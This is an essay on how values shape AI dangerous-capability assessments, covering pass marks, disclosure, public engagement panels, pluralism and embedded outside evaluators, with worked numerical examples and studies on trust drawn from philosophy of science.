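A rival laboratory can get closer to an answer because it has a similar model. It needs the exact procedure, including the prompts, tools and scoring rules, so that it can test its own model after two days of elicitation and again after two weeks. If the extra time raised the score by 6 points, that would roughly indicate how much the first developer missed and make an objection much harder to dismiss. But the rival may prefer to use the published procedure to justify stopping after two days itself. It may also attack a competitor's verdict for commercial reasons, so anyone who hears its objection should also ask for its results. Some of the details it needs could help attackers or reveal trade secrets, in which case the two companies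 would have to exchange them privately.

A regulator with the power to order new tests can revisit most choices in a recent assessment, for example by telling the developer to spend two more weeks on elicitation. While it can still affect the release, it needs to know which choices could change the verdict and how long each would take to test. If rescoring takes an afternoon and further elicitation takes two weeks, officials with ten days left can ask for the rescoring but not the elicitation. The regulator also needs staff who can judge the results. A regulator without the power to order tests is in much the same position as an independent researcher, though it may see confidential material.

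A business customer mainly wants to know how the developer's choices will affect its own work. A laboratory that buys access to a model needs to know what share of legitimate requests in its field the safeguards will block, and it needs notice when that changes. It can estimate the current share itself. If it tries 1,000 of its past requests and the model refuses 30, the true rate is probably between 2% and 4%. It can then ask for an exemption or choose another supplier. The trial doesn't measure how many dangerous requests get through, so a customer worried about misuse by its own staff still has to rely on tests by the developer or an outside assessor.

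Citizens need the least technical detail but the most help from other people. A citizen could use a plain statement of which mistake the developer preferred to risk and who would be harmed by it, and the name of an office that has to answer objections. She will seldom trace how a value choice affected the conclusion, but she can use disclosed values to decide whom to believe. Schroeder accepts that if a competent scientist shares her values, she has good reason to accept the scientist's conclusion without tracing how those values affected it. She can also be more confident when scientists with very different values agree, since one of them probably shares her values. If one reviewer mainly fears an attack and another mainly fears overregulation, and both consider the model safe, their agreement may be more useful to her than a complete list of the developer's choices.

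### Experiments on trust

There is little evidence on whether a disclosure makes people trust an assessor more or less. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, studied this using bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in some plastics that can interfere with hormones. In 2008 one US agency declared BPA safe while another programme expressed concern about its health effects. Part of the controversy is about which biological effects count as "adverse", a choice that involves value judgements.

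In their first experiment, 494 American adults recruited online read about a fictional scientist, Dr Riley Spence, and saw the final slide of a talk he had given. Spence concluded either that BPA harms people or that it does not. He either said that he prioritised economic growth, said that he prioritised public health, or did not mention values. Participants then rated him from 1 to 7 on qualities such as competence and honesty. The researchers had already asked them which of the two priorities they preferred.

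On average, naming economic growth lowered Spence's rating by 0.75 points and naming public health lowered it by 0.31. His conclusion had a larger effect than either disclosure, since he scored 1.05 points higher when he said BPA was harmful. The table shows how each disclosure changed his rating compared with saying nothing about values. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Participant's priority | Spence's conclusion | He names economic growth | He names public health |
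|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | BPA does no harm | −0.82* | −0.35 |
| Economic growth | BPA does harm | +0.01 | −0.34 |
| Public health | BPA does no harm | −1.16* | −0.04 |
| Public health | BPA does harm | −0.79* | −0.63* |

These ratings don't fit neatly with Intemann's summary, in which scientists lose most credibility with people who don't share their values. Participants who favoured economic growth marked Spence down by 0.82 points when he shared their priority and found no harm. His loss was a simple average of 0.74 points across the four cases where his conclusion suited his values, compared with 0.29 where it did not. This makes sense because a conclusion that goes against the assessor's leanings is less likely to be a product of them. A "dangerous" verdict is more convincing from a developer with a high pass mark for the same reason.

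These figures are rough, because only about 30 to 50 people with a given priority saw each version of the slide. Elliott and colleagues say the results are exploratory and need replication. In a second experiment, Spence recommended a policy on BPA instead of assessing the science, and the researchers found that this also affected how people responded to his values.

According to Intemann, a 2022 replication by Hicks and Lobato found no loss of credibility from disclosure, even among people with different values. In another 2022 study, Cologna and colleagues looked at climate scientists who communicated value judgments. Intemann reports that the scientists' perceived trustworthiness depended on people's own values or on whether they were inclined to support the policy in question. Together, the three studies don't justify a confident prediction that disclosure will reduce or increase trust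 in an assessor.

The BPA experiment also tested only a weak kind of disclosure. Spence named a broad priority, and the researchers did not vary whether he explained what he would have concluded under the other one. Schroeder would expect people to lose trust over a value they could not trace, so any loss of trust in Spence is poor evidence about a disclosure that lets readers backtrack. Trust ratings also don't show whether anyone made a better decision. A reader who learns that a developer used a pass mark of 70 instead of 60 should have less confidence in its "safe" verdicts, so a fall in her trust would mean the disclosure had worked.

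### Advisers who have warned their audience

A disclosure can also change how the assessor behaves. Metzen worries that advisers slant their advice more freely once listeners have been warned. This worry draws on work on financial conflicts of interest by Loewenstein, Sah and Cain, who call the effect moral licensing. Advisers may also exaggerate on purpose because they expect listeners to discount what they say.

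Suppose an adviser earns more when her client pays more for a house. Without a disclosure, she would value the house at \$240,000, although it is worth \$200,000. If she discloses her commission and expects the client to take 20% off her figure, she can raise it to \$300,000. A client who takes off 20% then ends up at \$240,000, the same figure as without the disclosure, while one who ignores the disclosure ends up at \$300,000.

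These findings about money probably apply only partly to values. The adviser profits from her client's mistake, while a toxicologist who prefers to risk a false alarm usually gains nothing if people overestimate a chemical's danger. The toxicologist may still exaggerate if she cares strongly about the outcome and expects readers to discount her warning. Licensing seems to require even less motive. An institute that has announced that it puts safety first could start rounding up every doubtful figure without much thought.

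The parallel with financial advice is closest for AI developers, because their values and their commercial interests often favour the same choices. A developer that wants to spare its customers needless restrictions will also sell more if it succeeds. If it discloses that it would rather risk missing a danger than impose needless restrictions, its staff may feel entitled to decide every close call in the model's favour.

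Metzen considers both effects plausible when the audience can't assess how the disclosed interest changed the advice. This is another reason to publish the data that readers need to recompute a result. A developer has little to gain from exaggerating an average if outsiders can calculate it from the individual attempts. The developer could also set its pass mark before the tests, which would leave fewer borderline cases to decide afterwards. Schroeder points out that many medical schools and journals now ban significant financial conflicts of interest instead of relying on disclosure. A similar ban on value judgments would be impossible because somebody has to choose the pass mark.

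### When the audience misunderstands science

The philosopher Stephen John thinks disclosure can do harm even when the assessor is honest and unbiased. As Intemann explains his 2018 argument, laypeople trust experts when they believe that scientific institutions uphold good standards, but many also mistakenly believe that good science must be free of values. If an expert admits that a value judgment influenced her result, they will wrongly conclude that she broke the rules and may reject a finding they had good reason to accept. John agrees that education could correct the false belief, but he worries that this would take too long when the public urgently needs to trust scientists, as with climate change.

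Intemann replies that these people are mistaken to lose trust, so John hasn't shown that disclosure reduces warranted trust. She admits that they would disbelieve scientists they ought to believe, so her case depends on concealment being worse.

She gives several reasons to think it is. Concealment leaves the public's misunderstanding of science uncorrected, which does damage even where values play no part. For example, some sceptics treat climate models as hypotheses and reject them when a short-term forecast fails, although scientists did not build the models for short-term forecasting. Concealment also wins trust by deceiving people, which fails to respect their autonomy, and they may discover the deception. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people noticed that official advice put public health ahead of their income, their children's schooling or their liberty. Anyone who believed that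 science should be free of values could then suspect the experts of dishonesty as well as bias.

Intemann concludes that John's argument qualifies the norm of value transparency but doesn't defeat it. Experts should disclose values and help correct false beliefs about how science works. They need not report every decision, just as an honest doctor doesn't tell a patient everything about an illness.

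Intemann's practical argument depends on how likely people are to discover the concealment. Suppose a scientific body would lose the trust of 5% of the public if it disclosed its value choices, and 30% if people discovered that it had concealed them. Concealment would lose less trust on average only if the chance of discovery were below one in six. A chance that low seems optimistic for a body that has many staff and works for decades. In the "Climategate" affair, leaked emails from the University of East Anglia led climate sceptics to accuse scientists of fraud. John uses the affair to illustrate the dangers of transparency, but Metzen notes that others blame the damage on a lack of transparency. Intemann also objects to deceiving people, and that objection applies however small the chance of discovery is.

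With AI, the strength of John's argument depends on whether the verdict is "safe" or a warning. People who wrongly distrust a "safe" verdict will be more cautious than they need to be, which does some harm but is seldom catastrophic. Wrongly distrusting a warning is more dangerous. If an institute announces that a model could help attackers and adds that it preferred to risk a false alarm, people who want fewer restrictions have an easy excuse to ignore the warning. The institute can weaken that excuse by disclosing how much its preference affected the verdict. A model that scored 75 in the virus test would get a warning whether the mark was 50, 60 or 70, and readers who know this can't blame the verdict on a cautious choice among those marks.

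## Whether representativeness and engagement can fill the gaps

Disclosure alone does little for readers who can neither recompute a verdict nor protect themselves by ignoring it. Elliott does not expect it to be enough. In his reply to his critics, he argues that transparency, representativeness and engagement each help offset weaknesses in the other two. Representativeness works less well when a society is polarised, or when it broadly accepts a value that people later find dubious. Engagement then offers a fair way to work through the disagreement. If people object to how the engagement was conducted, transparency lets them see which values shaped the result and reject it. Transparency misses some value choices, and there are others that readers cannot undo. Engagement can uncover some of the missed choices, and engagement and representativeness both help direct scarce research money to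 work based on justifiable values.

Douglas makes the stronger claim that the conditions "pull together", and finds it difficult to see how promoting one could fail to promote the others.

The conditions can make up for one another only if they fail on different choices. If assessors notice 12 of the 20 value-laden choices in an assessment, and a panel of outsiders has an even chance of spotting each of the other 8, about 4 will stay hidden. But if the panel comes from the same field as the assessors, and those 8 are defaults that everyone in the field learned as a student, all 8 may stay hidden.

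### What each condition needs from the others

Assessors can deliberately apply representative values only to choices they know they are making. Suppose a survey finds that the public considers a missed danger ten times as bad as a false alarm. The developer in the invented virus test therefore sets the pass mark at 48.5 and expects to miss about 1.6% of dangerous models. But its engineers have always spent two days on elicitation, nobody thinks of that as a choice, and the short effort lowers every model's score by 5 points. A mark of 48.5 then works like a mark of 53.5 for fully elicited models. It misses about 4.9% of the dangerous ones, which would suit somebody who thought a missed danger only 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than ten times as the public does.

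Changing who is on the team may partly solve this problem, because it can affect choices that nobody notices, which a survey can't do. Kourany (2018), in *Adding to the Tapestry*, points out that Elliott's book leaves out how values shape science through who belongs to scientific communities, who has influence in them and who is excluded. People bring their concerns even to choices they make without thinking. A team whose members speak five languages, for example, may test a model in all five without anyone proposing it as a policy. But nobody can check whether unnoticed choices have become more representative until somebody notices them, and people with different backgrounds who trained in the same methods will still share many defaults.

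Engagement also needs something to start from. A panel that doesn't know about elicitation won't ask how long it took. The starting point can be a list of choices, but it can also be an effect of the assessment. A biologist whose requests a model keeps refusing can work back from the refusals to the safeguard, and then to the safety margin behind it. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, give a similar reason for involving the people whom a policy affects. Researchers who work alone may overlook some of the relevant aims, and so not look for effects on them.

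Value choices are easier to trace from false alarms than from missed dangers. People notice when a model refuses their requests, but the victims of a future attack don't yet know they will be victims. An exercise that relies on complaints will therefore tend to uncover choices that are too strict and miss those that are too lenient.

Some of engagement's apparent success in filling the gaps also depends on how transparency is defined. Accountability, the most demanding of Metzen's grades of transparency, already includes an exchange with critics. An assessor who meets that standard has engaged with critics to some extent, so engagement can't be an independent remedy for its failures.

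Douglas's claim that the conditions support one another is plausible for the open exercises with the public that she has in mind, but less so for confidential reviews. METR could ask better questions because OpenAI shared secrets with it, but the public cannot follow the part of METR's argument that depends on those secrets.

### Who takes part, and how

Elliott credits Kourany with showing that engagement exercises can produce very different results depending on who participates and which procedures they follow. For example, a panel of nine might have to choose the pass mark for the virus test. Its security specialists think a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, which implies a mark of about 45. Its laboratory researchers think the two errors are equally bad, which implies a mark of 60.

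| Panel | Mark if the panel takes the middle preference | Mark if it takes the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 specialists, 4 researchers | 45 | 51.7 |
| 4 specialists, 5 researchers | 60 | 53.3 |

Giving one seat to a researcher instead of a specialist moves the mark by 15 points under one procedure and by less than 2 under the other. With the mark at 45, the test misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 69% of harmless ones. With the mark at 60, both rates are 16%.

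Kourany concludes that engagement presupposes representativeness, so it can't be the more basic condition. Before an engagement exercise begins, somebody has to decide whose views count, whether they count as much as the scientists', and how freely the organisers may edit or interpret them. These are questions of fairness, equality and respect, so the organisers need ethical principles to answer them.

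She thinks Elliott's account of representativeness is too vague to supply those principles. His examples of broad priorities include public health, economic growth and global security, but he doesn't say what these require or rule out. Almost any research serves at least one of them. A drug company that sells an overpriced copy of an existing medicine can claim to promote public health, and a scientist who designs the most heinous weapon can claim to promote global security. A developer could likewise defend setting the pass mark at 70 by appealing to economic growth, or at 45 by appealing to security.

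Kourany wants philosophers to argue for particular values and suggests the political philosopher John Rawls as one source. Rawls held that nobody deserves their natural talents or their starting place in society. From this he argued for fair equality of opportunity and for a system that benefits the least advantaged and protects them from harm. Kourany believes these principles would justify many of the values Elliott describes and exclude those behind much of the research by the drug, chemical and tobacco industries. A utilitarian argument might also work, and the case for a value would be stronger if several ethical theories supported it.

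Rawls's principles would help with the worst cases, but probably not much with setting a pass mark. Concern for the people who stand to lose most seems to favour a low mark, because an attack could kill them. But someone may also die because a false alarm delayed work on a treatment. Under Rawls's principles, the panel should take both deaths seriously, but the principles don't determine what the mark should be.

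Elliott refuses to treat any of the conditions as more fundamental than the others. He agrees that ethical argument settles some questions, such as whether to avoid racism and sexism, but expects it to leave most value judgments open. He hopes that people can agree on a fair form of engagement more easily than on all the other value judgments in science, though he concedes that his book doesn't work out which forms suit which circumstances. This hope is reasonable when nobody can predict a procedure's outcome. But anyone who knows the professions of the members of the panel of nine can predict the mark, so an argument about the mark would probably become an argument about who sits on the panel.

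Elliott also points to a related exchange in 2017 between the philosophers Kristina Rolin and Kristen Intemann. Rolin defended Helen Longino's ideal of a scientific community that meets certain conditions for discussion and scrutinises the values in its work. Intemann replied that this ideal does too little to exclude ethically problematic values, and that science should endorse some social values regardless of the outcome of the discussion. Elliott leaves the question for further research.

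### What makes a value judgment good

Even a perfectly fair panel could be wrong, because representative values could still be bad. Brown (2018), in *Weaving Value Judgment into the Tapestry of Science*, objects that Elliott lacks an account of what makes a value judgment good. Elliott defines a value as something desirable or worthy of pursuit, not just something people happen to desire, but his conditions mostly concern whether people agree. Brown cites the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who argued that powerful interests can instil "false needs" in people, so that a majority sincerely wants things that help to oppress it.

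Brown also asks how anyone would know that an engagement exercise had succeeded. Success might require that everybody agrees, that the scientists use the values they are given, or that the values are the right ones. Suppose the nine panellists all agree on a mark of 60 after a presentation that never mentioned the 16% of dangerous models that would get through, and the developer adopts it. The exercise has succeeded by the first two standards. To identify what went wrong, we need a standard for how well the panel reached its judgment.

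Brown follows the American philosopher John Dewey in wanting an inquiry into values that includes deliberation with stakeholders but does more than poll them or bring them to agreement. He doesn't want philosophers to overrule the public. Elliott's three conditions could be useful tools in this inquiry, but Brown doesn't think they are sufficient together, or that any of them is necessary in every context.

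Elliott agrees that people can reason about what is valuable, and he admits that the ambiguity Brown found reflects a tension in his thinking. But he thinks that evidence and argument leave even more room for disagreement about values than about scientific hypotheses. Since reasoning will seldom settle the matter, he argues, an inquirer should compare her conclusions with what other people value. She should scrutinize the majority's view, but not dismiss it merely because it conflicts with her theory. Elliott concedes that his book needed a fuller account of how to reason about values.

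Neither offers a test that assessors could use now, and Brown says he lacks the space in his commentary to defend a full account. His objection still gives organisers a reason to record what participants knew and why they decided as they did, as well as how they voted. If a panel accepts a high mark because it believes the safeguards will stop most attackers, and the safeguards then prove weak, the mark needs to be reviewed even though nobody's values have changed.

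### One set of values or several

Elliott's conditions could also make science less varied. In *Are transparency and representativeness of values hampering scientific pluralism?* (2021), the philosopher Van Bouwel examines transparency initiatives in political science and argues that they have drawbacks for scientific pluralism, the view that science should include multiple approaches. Researchers respond differently to a transparency requirement depending on the approach they use.

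The same problem could arise in AI. A rule that developers must publish their data and code would work for automated tests, but a weapons specialist may agree to take part in an exercise only if nobody publishes what she wrote. A developer that wanted to look transparent would therefore have a reason to run more automated tests and fewer exercises with people. But the weaknesses that kept Claude Mythos 5.1 below Anthropic's CB-2 threshold appeared mainly in the exercises with people.

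Van Bouwel finds that Elliott's account of representativeness shifts between the idea that scientists should use values with democratic legitimacy and the idea that some values are simply incorrect while others conform to our principles. His alternative starts from the variety of approaches in science. Each approach deals well with particular types of questions, and different groups may want answers to different questions. On this view, it matters more that the approaches together serve society's various groups than that each study reflects the whole of society.

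For example, two institutes might both use the virus test. One fears attacks and sets the mark for a dangerous model at 50, while the other fears overregulation and sets it at 70. Neither represents the public. Both would call a model that scores 80 dangerous, but they would disagree about one that scores 60, which would show everyone that the verdict depends on values. A single institute with a representative mark of 58 would call both models dangerous, and fewer readers would realise that the verdict on the second was close.

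One risk is that each group listens only to its own experts. Van Bouwel recognises this and emphasises "agonistic" channels, in which groups confront one another's views without having to resolve their differences. *Embracing Conflict* takes up his "interactive" pluralism and argues that an agonistic stance addresses limitations of approaches that rely on deliberation to legitimise values. *On elephants and octopuses* describes a pluralist model of policy advice that leaves policymakers to decide which perspectives should have more weight and does not aim for transparency or alignment of values.

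Van Bouwel also thinks that his version of representativeness could improve transparency without strict rules. That may work among academics, who often have access to the same material and enjoy pointing out one another's assumptions. AI developers hold information that nobody else has, so fixed disclosure rules still seem necessary, provided they allow for different kinds of evidence. Pluralism is also hard to arrange here, because each additional assessor needs access to the model, and the developer still has to choose one set of safeguards.

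### Handing choices back to policymakers

If assessors can't find values that everybody accepts, they might return the value-laden choices to policymakers. In a 2017 chapter on climate advice, Brown and the philosopher Joyce Havstad argued that this doesn't work, because the choices are too many and too entangled for scientists to hand back one at a time. Hicks, in *Elliott and Richards, Exploring Inductive Risk*, identifies the two models they criticise as the political scientist Roger Pielke's "honest broker", who sets out policy alternatives, and Edenhofer and Kowarsch's "pragmatic-enlightened model".

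Edenhofer and Kowarsch compare researchers to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. In their model, an assessment has three stages:

1. Researchers and stakeholders define the problem and the aims at stake, including rival definitions where people disagree.
2. They explore several policy pathways, each a combination of aims and means, and trace the consequences of each, including side effects.
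3. After policymakers have chosen and carried out a policy, researchers study what actually happened, and the findings feed into the next assessment.

The model's main feature is a loop between aims and means, in which the effects of the means can change the aims. In a hypothetical example, a government wants to keep warming below 2°C at the lowest cost, and its carbon taxes and renewable energy subsidies lead to a large increase in bioenergy. The crops take up land, which may raise food prices and cause new greenhouse gas emissions. The government now has to add food security to its aims, and it may even reconsider the 2°C goal. Nobody could have asked it in advance how it weighed food security against warming, because nobody had yet seen the conflict between them.

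Edenhofer and Kowarsch hold that facts and values are always entangled, and they reject the idea that scientists can recommend neutral means to aims that politicians have fixed. Their dispute with Havstad and Brown is therefore about whether a map of alternatives gives policymakers enough control over the values in it.

A simpler case shows why handing over choices one at a time fails. In the hypothetical assessment that compared a model with human experts, the verdict reversed only if the developer changed the elicitation time, the number of attempts and the choice of experts together. An official asked about each choice separately, with the other two held fixed, would find each time that her answer didn't change the verdict. She might reasonably leave all three to the developer, and her values would then have no effect even though the developer had consulted her about every choice.

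Edenhofer and Kowarsch avoid part of this problem because policymakers in their model see whole pathways instead of isolated choices. But a map of 1.5°C, 2°C and 3.5°C futures relies on the same climate models and economic assumptions for all three, which policymakers don't choose. Somebody also has to decide which pathways to draw. Edenhofer and Kowarsch see the danger and quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". They want stakeholders to help select the pathways but do not discuss how. *Climate science advice and values* (2024), a later study of Edenhofer and Kowarsch's model, also concludes that the model fails to defer the choices, because of complexity and because every decision is value-laden. It suggests that empirical research on stakeholder participation could help fix some of the problems.

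Brown's objection goes further, since he thinks that both models, and Elliott's support for letting readers backtrack, show ambivalence about whether scientists should make value judgments at all. Brown and Havstad argue in *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy* that the dominant ways of organising science advice assign facts to science and values to policy. This lets political interests influence the advice while still claiming the authority of objective science for it.

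The criticism seems right about full deferral, but it is weaker against a modest version in which assessors hand over a few large choices and take responsibility for the rest. A policymaker can learn from a map that a policy she likes would raise food prices, even though she can't choose every parameter in a climate model.

### Choices to settle in advance

Some large choices come up in almost every assessment, so the public or its representatives could settle them as general policy before anyone tests a particular model. How to treat doubtful results is a good candidate, because testers know in advance that some attempts will succeed by dubious means, even if they don't know which.

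Take a single doubtful result that will decide the verdict, and let $q$ be the chance that it reflects a real ability. With $c_M$ as the cost of a missed danger and $c_F$ as the cost of a false alarm, counting it as a success has the lower expected cost if

$$q > \frac{c_F}{c_F+c_M}$$

If participants consider a missed danger ten times as bad as a false alarm, the testers should count the result as a success whenever $q$ is above 1/11, or about 9%. If participants consider the errors equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Participants can compare the two errors without learning about logistic curves, and they have less reason to bend the rule because nobody knows yet which model it will affect.

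Other choices allow a similar division of labour:

| Choice | What participants could settle in advance | What assessors would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful results | How much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm | How likely it is that the result reflects a real ability |
| Uncertain verdicts | Whether doubt should lead to stricter safeguards | How much doubt remains |
| Elicitation | What kind of attacker the tests should represent | Whether the testers tried as hard as that attacker would |
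| Untested hazards | What to assume until somebody runs a test | Whether a new hazard falls under the rule |
| Expert ratings | Which fields the experts come from, and what happens when they disagree | The ratings themselves |

Values can also affect the judgments in the last column. A tester who dislikes false alarms may estimate $q$ at 5% where a colleague would say 15%, and with a limit of 9%, those estimates lead to different verdicts.

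General rules can also have unexpected effects, as METR's scoring rule did for GPT-5.6 Sol. A sensible policy would therefore set conditions for reopening a rule, for example whenever a reasonable alternative would more than double or halve the estimate. The third stage of Edenhofer and Kowarsch's model would also be useful. Once a year, participants could see how many requests their rules had blocked and which dangers the rules had missed, then revise them. Edenhofer and Kowarsch warn that governments sometimes oppose such reviews because they don't want their policies evaluated, and developers may feel the same.

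### Public participation in AI assessment

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for how an AI model should behave. Anthropic then trained a model on the results, which overlapped by roughly half with the principles it had written itself. The exercise shows that a developer can change a model based on the views of many ordinary people. But the participants were deciding how a model should treat its users, not how dangerous its abilities could become before it needed stricter safeguards. A tester can't work out where to put a pass mark from a preference for honest or impartial answers.

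Asking participants about danger is harder, partly because they would want to know the error rates. The virus test has exact error rates because it is invented. With a real threshold, nobody can say what share of the models that could help with a novel weapon would be missed, because there are no past cases to count. Participants could still say how much worse one error is than the other, but they wouldn't know how often either happens.

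The specialists who rated Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's biology exercises had a narrower influence on the company's verdict, because Anthropic had already set the threshold. A specialist who believed that saving an expert team several months was dangerous enough could give the model a high rating, but that would not change what the threshold measured.

Time is another obstacle. Douglas notes that building trust with communities takes time, especially where earlier academics neglected people or collected their data and left. The work slows publication and ties researchers to one place. Climate assessment can accommodate this more easily. Edenhofer and Kowarsch mention a stakeholder meeting that the IPCC's working group on mitigation held in August 2012 for a report published in 2014.

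AI developers release models much faster than they could consult the public about them. METR had 10 business days to test Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released three weeks after Mythos 5.1. Even a brisk public exercise might take 12 weeks: four to recruit people, four for the sessions, and four to write up the results and respond. If Anthropic ran such an exercise for every model, the results would arrive after it had made the decisions they were meant to inform.

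An exercise on general rules would not have this problem. Anthropic published at least five system cards between May and September 2026, and one set of rules from the previous winter could have applied to them all. For questions the rules didn't cover, a developer could keep a standing panel of people who already understood the tests and could answer within days. After a year or two, though, the panel's members would know the company's staff and vocabulary well, and might judge less like the public they were meant to represent.

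### Outside evaluators and audits

Bringing in experts is quicker than organising a public exercise. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators. An evaluator who works inside a company during testing could see choices while they are still open. She could ask for two more weeks of elicitation before the developer settles on a score, whereas a reader of the finished system card cannot know what the extra time would have shown. She could also ask about defaults the engineers no longer notice. How much the public gains will depend on terms such as who selects and pays the evaluators, whether they can see tests the company decides not to report, and whether they can publish a disagreement without its approval.

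Better scrutiny doesn't make the values representative. Evaluators bring their own views about which errors matter, and may share those views with the people they are checking. Douglas describes a scientist at the University of Alberta who reconstructed the horsepox virus from mail-order DNA. His university and the Canadian government did not object, because horsepox does not infect people. But it is related to smallpox, so publishing a successful method created serious security issues. The journal *Science* turned the paper down, partly because of those issues. *PLOS One* published it after its committee on research with dangerous uses judged it acceptable. Many scientists thought publishing it was a terrible mistake.

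The university, the government and the journal's committee could all have stopped the work, so another layer of similar reviewers might not have helped. Douglas thinks scientists can be so attracted by funding and an interesting technical problem that they forget to ask whether they should do the work. She wants people less distracted by such things to help govern the research. Brown and Havstad quote Dewey's warning that experts inevitably become "a class with private interests and private knowledge". An embedded evaluator who moves between a few AI companies and testing institutes could easily fit that description, even if she is honest.

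Evaluators could still help apply values that others chose. If a public exercise had settled how to treat doubtful results, an embedded evaluator could check before a release that testers had applied the rule, without substituting her own opinion about how to weigh missed dangers against false alarms.

The annual audits under Illinois's SB 315 would come too late to influence most individual releases, because developers publish new models so often. They are better suited to checking whether a developer has followed its general rules. If a developer logs 300 doubtful results and breaks its own rule in 15 of them, an auditor who checks 30 at random has about an 80% chance of finding at least one violation, but she would miss any among results that nobody logged as doubtful. A developer whose rule was to count every doubtful result as a failure could also pass the audit every year, even if hardly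 anyone outside the company would have accepted that rule.
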